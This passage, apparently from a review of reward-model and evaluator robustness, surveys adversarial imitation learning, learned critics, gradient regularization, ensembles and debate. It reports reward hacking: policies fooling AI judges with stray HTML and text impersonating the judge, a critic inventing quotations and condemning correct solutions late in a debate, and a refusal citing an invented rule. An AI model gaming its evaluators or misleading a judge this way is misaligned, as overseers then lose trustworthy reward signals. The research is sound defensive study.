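Ho and Ermon (2016) applied the GAN game to behaviour in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, a method known as GAIL. It starts from a fixed set of recordings of an expert, and nobody has to write a reward. The policy first acts in the environment. The discriminator then learns to tell the policy's situations and actions from the expert's. Finally, the policy trains on the reward

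−log(1 − D)

where D is the estimated probability that the expert produced the action. An action gets a reward of 0.69 if D is 50 percent and 2.3 if D is 90 percent. The loop then repeats, and a limit on each policy update keeps the KL divergence between successive policies small.

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, controlling a humanoid robot, GAIL matched the expert with every amount of data they tried. Behavioural cloning, which learns to predict the expert's next action, never got above 60 percent of the expert's performance on this task, because small errors led the robot into situations that the expert's recordings did not cover. But GAIL needed a lot of practice, about as much as it took to train the experts on the true reward.

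### Discriminators that learn the wrong difference

These first tests gave the discriminator compact measurements of the robot's state. Camera images contain many more differences between expert and policy, and some have nothing to do with the task. In *Task-Relevant Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Żołna, Reed and colleagues (2019) trained simulated robot arms from images, using 100 human demonstrations per task. GAIL could learn to lift a red block if they ended each attempt early once the discriminator's score stayed high. But when they added two blocks irrelevant to the task, GAIL's best average reward fell from about 165 to about 30, out of a possible 200.

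The discriminator had memorized where the blocks stood at the start of each of the 100 demonstrations, so it could recognize the expert perfectly regardless of how well the robot lifted anything. In a control experiment, the researchers started the policy's training attempts from the same positions as the demonstrations, which made the shortcut useless, and GAIL did much better. The discriminator also misclassified 25 new demonstrations by the same kind of expert as the policy's work.

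The discriminator was right for an irrelevant reason, so its rewards contained little information about the task. Unlike in the exploits in earlier sections, the policy didn't fool the discriminator, and couldn't have, because it had no control over where the blocks started. Żołna and colleagues explain that the problem gets worse as the policy improves, because its movements look more like the expert's and the discriminator has to rely on whatever other differences remain. Cutting successful attempts short helps because it keeps most successes out of the policy's data, so success still distinguishes the expert.

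The remedy, TRAIL, uses the first ten frames of each recording. Neither the expert nor the policy has done anything yet, so the discriminator can only distinguish them by irrelevant features. Whenever it classifies at least half of these frames correctly, TRAIL reverses the discriminator's loss on them, so that it unlearns the features it used. With the two extra blocks present, TRAIL earned a reward of about 180. It also worked when the expert's gripper was a different colour from the policy's.

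TRAIL works because the researchers could identify data that differed only in irrelevant ways. The equivalent for a reward model would be pairs of answers that people know are equally good but that differ in style or length. Such pairs would help only with the irrelevant features on which the answers differ.

Ovinnikov and Buhmann (2023), in *Regularizing Adversarial Imitation Learning Using Causal Invariance*, tried to avoid having to identify such data. They give the example of a classifier that tells cows from camels by the background. Grass predicts cows only in some collections of photographs, whereas the animal's shape works in all of them. Their method penalizes a discriminator if rescaling its output would improve its predictions in any one setting, because a feature that works equally well in every setting needs no rescaling. This requires data from varied settings, such as several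 experts or several stages of the policy's training.

The penalty had mixed results. On a simple navigation task, it improved results in only 16 of the 32 combinations of method, penalty strength and number of discriminator updates tested, although Ovinnikov and Buhmann describe the improvement as consistent. It helped more with simulated robots. For a four-legged robot trained with GAIL, the penalty raised the average reward from 2,163 to 4,291, about the same as the expert's, although results varied a lot between runs. For another robot, it raised the average reward from 942 to 2,353, still far below the expert's 9,019.

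### Good results for the wrong reason

A policy can also gain from the way a discriminator's output is converted into a reward. *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* (Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues, 2021) compared more than 50 design choices by training over 500,000 agents on ten tasks. In five of the tasks, an attempt could end early, for instance when a robot fell over.

GAIL's usual reward, −log(1 − D), is always positive, so a robot earns more by staying upright longer, whether or not it moves like the expert. If D is 50 percent throughout, 1,000 steps earn 693 points and 100 steps earn 69. The alternative reward, log D, is always negative, so falling over at once would limit the total penalty. The positive reward did much better on these tasks, and Orsini and colleagues concluded that its bias toward longer episodes, not imitation, was responsible for much of the learning.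 When they removed the bias by also scoring the time after an early ending, the advantage disappeared. The bias happened to favour good behaviour on these tasks, so the usual measure of success did not reveal the problem.

Adversarial training often made policies that started with behavioural cloning worse at first, because the discriminator and a second network that guided the updates were still untrained. Ye and colleagues saw a related effect with text. When they skipped the discriminator's prior training, their 7-billion-parameter student scored 49.0 instead of 50.8, which put it slightly below ordinary fine-tuning. Orsini and colleagues also found that the best design choices differed between demonstrations by humans and those by another program, so success at imitating programs may not carry over to imitating people.

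Stable training can also conceal failure. *KlaskTron-IL* (Sohm, Ramachandran and D'Andrea, 2026) tested imitation on Klask, a table game in which two players use magnets to move pegs and knock a ball into each other's goals. During GAIL training, the discriminator's loss stayed near 0.68 and its accuracy at 55 to 60 percent. At the ideal equilibrium, where the policy is indistinguishable from the expert, the loss would be 0.69 and the accuracy 50 percent. By these measures, the policy was imitating the expert almost perfectly.

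The policy trained against the discriminator played badly. It drifted passively toward the centre and got its peg stuck in its own goal more often than a policy trained by behavioural cloning. The discriminator had learned something sensible, since its score rose steadily as the peg got closer to the ball. But its estimate that the expert was playing changed only from 50 to 52 percent over the whole range of distances, so the policy gained little by moving closer.

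Sohm and colleagues caution that they can't be sure this weak signal caused the poor play. The expert never moved faster than 0.2 metres per second, while the GAIL policy moved at its maximum of 1 metre per second on 99.65 percent of steps. A discriminator can have low accuracy either because it is weak or because the policy imitates the expert well. Here the discriminator was probably weak, since a good one should have been able to tell the policy from the expert by speed alone.

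### Critics that learn alongside language models

Several recent methods train a critic together with a language model on tasks without an automatic check. In *Escaping the Verifier* (2025), one model serves as both critic and policy. The critic sees an expert's answer and the policy's answer and tries to pick the expert's. The policy earns reward when the critic picks wrongly, and both can earn partial reward when the critic declares a tie. The critic also trains on answers from every earlier stage so that it can still detect faults from those stages. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) combines rewards from a program that verifies correctness with a discriminator trained on human demonstrations, which covers qualities that nobody specified in advance.

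*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the critic a narrower task, which is to name one thing that is probably wrong with an answer, such as a false claim in a biography or a test that a program will fail. An outside validator then checks it. The critic earns the reward if the validator confirms the error, and the policy earns it otherwise. The critic therefore can't lower the policy's reward merely by recognizing its style.

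In one experiment, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight-sentence biographies, which the validator checked against Wikipedia. The share of correct claims in the biographies rose from 65.3 to 88.9 percent. A method that checked every claim reached 86.7 percent but needed 439,000 checks instead of 77,000. Training on a frozen reward model reached 72.3 percent.

The researchers also froze RLAC's own critic to see whether its continued learning mattered. These are the results for a 4-billion-parameter model:

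| Training | Correct claims per biography | Incorrect claims | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6 | 12.1 | 61.9% |
| Frozen critic | 17.8 | 3.8 | 82.5% |
| Critic that keeps learning | 21.6 | 4.8 | 81.7% |

The policy trained against the frozen critic scored slightly better on the main measure, but partly because it said less, and its biographies contained fewer correct claims than before training. The policy trained against the learning critic made more correct claims and far fewer false ones.

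On programming tasks, the share of the frozen critic's tests that exposed a real error fell from 42.3 to 33.9 percent as the policy adapted, while the learning critic's share stayed above 39 percent. The difference in the policy's final performance was small. On one benchmark, it solved 92.1 percent of problems after training with the frozen critic and 93.3 percent after training with the learning one, up from 91.5 percent before training.

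### Where correct labels come from

The GAN precedent supports updating an evaluator as its policy changes, but most reward models lack the automatic, always correct labels that a GAN's discriminator gets. Samples from the data set are labeled real and anything the generator produces is labeled fake, including new kinds of fakes. This is why retraining could pull the generator back from 10 in the earlier example.

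A reward model has to judge how good an answer is, and knowing the answer's source isn't enough to determine that. When a policy starts writing a new kind of answer, someone has to decide whether it is an improvement or an exploit. Collecting new human judgments during training is slow and expensive, and answers that fool the reward model may also fool people or another AI judge.

Treating all the policy's answers as fakes avoids this problem, but it trains the policy to imitate the expert. If the policy correctly answers a question that the expert got wrong, the discriminator still learns to score the expert's answer higher. At the ideal equilibrium, the policy matches the expert's examples, including their mistakes. This is useful for copying a stronger model, but it offers no clear way to train a policy to do better than the best available examples.

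RLAC avoids this limit by having the validator judge each claim or test, so its success depends on the validator's verdicts. When Wu and colleagues replaced those verdicts with random ones, the 4-billion-parameter model's share of correct claims fell to 60.7 percent, slightly below where it had started. Random verdicts are an extreme case, and RLAC still improved programming results with a validator that made some mistakes.

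## Can the evaluator be kept ahead of the policy?

RLAC gets its labels from a validator, but people usually have to label new answers for a reward model. A dispute that followed the Go results came to be mainly about whether people can do this well enough and soon enough.

### Is an exploit only a delay?

FAR.AI argued in *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* that policies will exploit the models that train them. The opposing view is that training on human feedback tolerates exploits well. When the policy finds one, people mark down the resulting answers and developers retrain the reward model, after which the exploit no longer earns a high reward. The reward model therefore only has to be accurate about what the current policy writes, for long enough to collect the next batch of comparisons, rather than robust to every possible text. Exploits use up human labels,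 which makes training less efficient, but larger models have tended to need fewer labels.

FAR.AI agrees that human correction helps, but doubts that it can keep up with the policy, and points out that people can't correctly label answers they can't judge. It also notes that reward models updated this way still gave high scores to gibberish, so developers needed a KL penalty as well.

How much efficiency is lost depends on how far each correction generalizes. Suppose a wrong answer can be disguised with any combination of ten features, such as a confident tone or an invented citation. If the reward model learns to discount each feature separately, ten corrections are enough. If it needs a correction for every combination, it needs 2^10 − 1 = 1,023. With twenty features, the numbers are 20 and about a million. People could manage the exploits if corrections worked feature by feature, but they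 probably couldn't keep up if every combination needed its own.

If exploits only cause delay, quality should dip and recover with each update, and the number of labels needed should stay manageable as models improve. If FAR.AI is right, that number should grow quickly on new kinds of work, and approval should rise but correctness should not on work that people can't check. Wen and colleagues found that approval rose without correctness when their evaluators had only a few minutes per answer.

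How often the evaluator is updated also matters. In one of Wang's pairings, a small policy had reached half of the possible increase in accepted wrong answers by step 26. Updating the evaluator every 100 steps would have been too late, but updating it every five steps might have been in time.

The delay view also assumes that correcting an exploit removes all its effects on the policy. That may be wrong, since training GPT-OSS-120B to reward hack also strengthened its general tendency to follow the grader. Developers could guard against this by returning the policy to a checkpoint from before the exploit, updating the reward model and training again. The extra compute would directly measure how much the reward model's weakness adds to training.

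### Keeping the policy where the evaluator is accurate

Developers can reduce the need for corrections by keeping the policy away from answers that the evaluator misjudges. A KL penalty attempts this by limiting how far the policy moves, with the mixed results described earlier. Ackermann and colleagues propose *gradient regularization*, which lets the policy move but steers it away from places where the score changes abruptly. If J is the policy's average score and ∇J is the gradient of J with respect to the policy's weights, training maximizes

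J − γ·‖∇J‖²

where γ sets the strength of the penalty. This favours broad plateaus in the score over narrow peaks.

Narrow peaks are suspicious because true quality should change gradually. If two answers mean nearly the same thing but the evaluator scores them 3 points apart, at least one score is probably wrong. Ackermann and colleagues prove that such pairs raise the reward model's loss above the best achievable loss by at least

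2·(σ(K) − σ(m))²·P

where K is the gap in scores, m is the largest gap that true quality allows between such similar answers, and P is how often the policy writes such pairs. With K = 3, m = 0.5 and P = 10 percent, the excess is at least 0.022. Another part of their argument assumes continuous actions, like a robot's movements, so it applies to text only by analogy.

The experiments are more persuasive. Ackermann and colleagues trained two small Qwen2.5 policies on grade-school math problems, using either a fixed rule or a 1.5-billion-parameter AI judge. The judge saw the correct answer and gave a score from 1 to 5. The table shows the policies' true accuracy on test problems after training:

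| Policy | Reward | No penalty | KL penalty | Gradient regularization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | Fixed rule | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 0.5 billion | AI judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5 billion | Fixed rule | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |
| 1.5 billion | AI judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |

The larger policy started at 37.5 percent, so training against the judge without a penalty destroyed nearly all of its ability to answer correctly. Unpenalized training produced excess brackets and new HTML tags that fooled the judge. Gradient regularization prevented most of the damage, though the larger policy still scored 8 points lower when trained with the judge than with the fixed rule. The method adds little training time, because generating answers takes far longer than updating the policy.

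The gradient also grew as exploitation began, so developers who have no gold standard could use it as a warning sign. But Ackermann and colleagues point out that an evaluator could have a broad plateau of wrong scores. Their method might then lead the policy there, and developers would get no warning from the gradient. They did not see this happen. The refusal that cited an invented rule may sit on such a plateau, since it earned top marks on almost any prompt and might still earn them after much rewording.

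Their results also suggest that the outcome depends on how a policy moves away from its starting point, as well as how far it moves. Reference Resets periodically replace the reference policy in the KL penalty with the current policy. If every round reached its optimum, i rounds with a penalty of β would produce the same policy as using a penalty of β/i from the start, because each round would multiply the policy by exp(r/β). In practice, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter summarizer's win rate from 62.2 to 78.1 percent, and no weaker fixed penalty matched that. Ackermann and colleagues attribute the difference to flatter regions of the score. For a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, however, resets made no real difference.

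### Several evaluators at once

If one evaluator has blind spots, several might cover for one another. To see when this works, write each evaluator's score as

score = quality + c + e

where c is an error that all the evaluators share and e is specific to one of them. Averaging n evaluators with independent specific errors leaves an error with variance

Var(c) + Var(e)/n

Suppose each evaluator's error has a part shared with the other evaluators and an independent part, each with variance 1. Averaging the evaluators' scores lowers the total error variance from 2 with one evaluator to 1.25 with four and 1.01 with a hundred. Averaging doesn't reduce the shared part, and a policy can keep learning to exploit it.

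*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that an ensemble of unbiased evaluators brings the policy's true reward toward the best achievable level. The shortfall shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of evaluators, so halving it takes four times as many. But developers often fine-tune all the evaluators from the same base model, which tends to give them the same errors.

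*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) explains that disagreement between evaluators doesn't reveal these shared errors. Suppose three judges score an exploit at 9, 9 and 9, and an unusual but excellent answer at 9, 8 and 6. Lowering the reward when judges disagree would favour the exploit even more. An error that raises the scores of all answers to a prompt equally does no harm, since it doesn't change which answer scores best.

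In *Helping or Herding?*, Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023) found that ensembles of reward models reduced overoptimization compared with single models. Ensembles whose members were pretrained separately generalized better than those whose members differed only in fine-tuning. Even so, some exploits got high scores from every member of the separately pretrained ensembles.

*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) trained a policy on grade-school math problems against several evaluators instead of one. The reward became smoother, but late in training it still rose while accuracy fell, apparently because the policy had found answers that all the evaluators rated highly. Evaluators can also share the opposite error. Yue and Vance found that when several judges underrate the same correct answers, a policy trained against a jury of them still learns to say "I don't know".

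### Evaluators that learn during training

An ensemble whose members are never updated is as fixed as a single evaluator. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* concludes that robust judges will probably need continual development, including adversarial training and revised rubrics as well as ensembles.

The standard way to keep a reward model ahead of the policy is to repeat the whole training procedure. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) describes a loop in which developers collect comparisons of the policy's answers, train a reward model on them and optimize a policy against it. The experiments use a much larger reward model in place of human labellers, which makes the loop easy to study but assumes that a reliable source labels every new exploit.

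Agents that use websites and apps raise the same problem. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes WebRL, which trains its reward model on the current policy's attempts to keep up with new behaviour. Another system, ProRe, gives the evaluator better evidence by having it check the app's state directly instead of reading a log of the agent's actions. The survey still lists keeping judges robust under sustained training as an open problem.

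New labels are expensive, so some researchers try to update the reward model without them. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) introduces R2M, which gives the reward model access to the policy's *hidden states*, the internal numbers the policy computes as it processes a text. After each policy update, R2M takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each group, treats the higher-scoring one as better, and trains a small part of the reward model on that pair. A second term in the loss widens the differences between scores within the group.

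On AlpacaEval 2, a chatbot benchmark, R2M raised the length-adjusted win rate of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained with GRPO from 29.5 to 35.6 percent. The hidden states contributed to this gain, since updating only the reward model's scoring layer gave 32.0 percent. In a similar experiment, replacing the hidden states with random noise produced a worse policy than ordinary training did. R2M also raised the reward model's accuracy from 72.3 to 78.6 percent on the test set of UltraFeedback, a collection of answers compared by an AI model.

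This shows that a policy's internal state contains useful information about quality, but R2M has no obvious way to correct an exploit. Suppose an exploit scores 3 and a good answer scores 1. R2M labels the exploit as the better answer, and its loss on the pair is −log σ(2) ≈ 0.13. Widening the gap to 3 points reduces the loss to 0.05, so the update pushes the exploit's score further above the good answer's. The hidden states might counteract this by changing the scores before R2M chooses the pair, but benchmark wins and accuracy on a fixed test set don't show that they do.

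### Training a critic to help the judge

Another approach keeps the evaluator frozen but trains an assistant for it. Kenton and colleagues tested this with *debate*, in which two AIs argue before a judge. One player, Alice, solves a mathematics problem, and the other, Bob, criticizes her solution. The judge is the same frozen model as in their baseline runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. It reads the solution and the criticism, then decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. Alice's reward is the share of eight verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the share against her.

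A single policy plays both roles and learns from both, so the critic improves along with the solver. Each player also reasons privately before writing. The researchers compared debate with training on the judge's verdicts alone and with training on the true answers:

| Source of reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems | After the peak |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% | Falls |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% | Stays near the peak |
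| True answers | 77.3% | Levels off |

The critic recovered about 45 percent of the gap between training on the judge and training on true answers. That is only 2 points, based on three runs without a critic and four with one. Kenton and colleagues think it matters more that accuracy lasted. On tasks without known answers, developers can't tell when accuracy has peaked, so they can't rely on stopping training then.

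Without a critic, the judge's verdicts became less accurate as training went on, but with one, their accuracy stayed about the same. The critic probably helps because a judge working alone has to find an error somewhere in a long, confident solution, while a judge with a critic often only has to check the step the critic has pointed to. Bob, the critic, can also earn reward by exposing any trick that begins to fool the judge. Bob learned to point out skipped steps and unjustified claims, and Alice's solutions late in training no longer contained the commentary impersonating the judge that had spread through the other runs.

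Kenton and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the judge stayed accurate. Slower training may be part of the reason. They cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep debate stable, and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions, so the policy had less opportunity to learn exploits in a given number of steps.

The critic apparently has to keep learning. In preliminary runs, a frozen critic gave no better results than no critic. Gould and colleagues (2026), whose work Kenton and colleagues discuss, found instead that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimizing it through self-play added little. However, they imitated training by selecting the best of several samples, which may not have produced exploits that a frozen critic would miss.

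Simpler changes to the judge's task failed. When the judge compared two solutions instead of grading one, the policy exploited it faster, because the judge's preferences depended on more than correctness. Requiring solutions in short numbered steps lowered peak accuracy and led to worse exploitation later.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob's reward depends on convincing the judge that Alice is wrong, whether or not she is. In preliminary runs without a length limit, Bob's critiques became much longer and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured long arguments. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, as Kenton and colleagues report in a post about the work. Bob also had the advantage of seeing Alice's solution before replying, while Alice had to write a solution that would withstand any critique he made.

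A critic that always wins leaves the solver with nothing to learn, because correct solutions then earn no more than wrong ones.

The researchers capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words and penalized longer ones, which kept the contest balanced but did not make Bob honest. One version of the prompt told Bob to confirm correct solutions. Bob often did so early in training but rarely by the end, because its reward favoured attacking them. It quibbled over the wording of problems, and at the 150-word limit it used bold type and emphatic language. When the researchers weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and accused Alice of misreading the problem.

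Kenton and colleagues can accept some dishonesty from Bob, the critic, because developers would keep only the first answer from Alice, the solver, in deployment. But Bob could mislead the judge into giving Alice the wrong reward. When the judge was weakened, letting Alice reply to the critique kept the judge more accurate, and Alice came close to the accuracy she reached with the normal judge and no reply. However, Alice's replies also used capital letters and accusations, so the extra turn gave the judge more to consider but didn't make either player more truthful.

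The 150-word limit may also be too short to explain a subtle error. And a critic can know that a solution is wrong but fail to convince the judge. In a separate test, the researchers trained Bob using the true answers. It learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, but was slow to learn how to convince the judge.

A similar experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) went less well. Kenton and colleagues report that the solver's accuracy rose, but the critic exploited the judge with spurious objections, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. In a longer version of the debate, the critic learned to agree with a solution at first and then condemn it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply.

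Kenton and colleagues say one difference is the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues' 30-billion-parameter Qwen model could already solve most of its problems, and its reasoning was limited to 768 tokens. If 90 percent of solutions are correct, an honest critic can win at most 10 percent of the debates, and nearly all further reward has to come from misleading the judge. Kenton and colleagues' solver initially got about a third of its answers wrong, so their critic could earn much more reward by finding real errors. This suggests that keeping debate honest may become harder as the solver improves.

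The solver can keep improving for a while as the judge gets worse, provided that correct solutions still earn more reward on average than wrong ones. If the judge accepts 30 percent of correct solutions and 10 percent of wrong ones, correct solutions still earn three times as much. A developer who tracks only the judge's accuracy or only the solver's could therefore misread the run.

The judge also needs some ability of its own. In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal found that debate improved on a single adviser only when the judge was above a certain level of capability. Judges above that level included Claude Opus 4.5, with Opus 4.6 debating. A critic can help a judge somewhat weaker than itself, but this result gives no reason to expect that it can help a very weak one.

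### Does patching converge?

In their post, Kenton and colleagues suggest that policies trained hard against any fixed source of reward will find and exploit its flaws unless something is added to prevent it. Every policy they trained on the judge alone did so. The evidence doesn't support this as a general rule, since some of the patched judges described earlier held up for whole training runs. Those runs were short, though, and most tested for simple exploits such as empty answers.

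The Go results show that correct labels aren't enough to make patching converge. The rules of Go determined the winner of every game without error, yet after nine rounds of patching, a new adversary still won most of its games against KataGo. Human labels are slower to collect and less reliable, so the Go results support FAR.AI on this point.

The KataGo results are less decisive about frequent updates. In each of the nine rounds, the new adversary trained against a frozen KataGo, and the adversaries used an average of nearly 570 GPU-days per round. That is like leaving a reward model unchanged until the policy has thoroughly exploited it. An evaluator updated every few steps gives the policy less time to search each version for flaws. The final KataGo also beat the adversaries it had trained against most of the time, and the delay view requires only that this kind of success be repeated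 often enough.

Frequent updates still have to remove flaws faster than the policy can switch between them. When Lyu and colleagues blocked one exploit, the policy sometimes adopted another only 10 or 20 steps later. When Kenton and colleagues trained on a fifth of their problems, learning to persuade the judge carried over to new problems better than learning mathematics did, perhaps because a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one problem to the next. If so, a flaw that remains on a small share of prompts could affect the policy's answers everywhere.

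A patched evaluator may also look safer than it is if developers test it only with the attack they used to patch it. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* gives an example from image recognition. Networks trained to resist small changes to images withstood the usual attacks, but images designed to fool a different network still fooled them. The reward model that Bukharin and colleagues retrained could have the same weakness.

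In 2023, FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that researchers would solve adversarial robustness before AI transforms society, and a 35 percent chance that they would never solve it. It was more hopeful about methods that work even when the helper models have flaws. This puts it closer to its critics than the dispute suggests, since both sides would accept an exploitable evaluator if its mistakes were corrected before they did much harm.

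Disagreement is greatest over work that people can't judge, where the experiments provide the least evidence. Kenton and colleagues used mathematics problems with a single correct answer so that they could measure exploitation. They warn that on subjective questions, a judge may find it much harder to tell a persuasive argument from a sound one. A critic could still point out a suspicious claim in an answer to such a question, but someone would have to know whether the objection was right.
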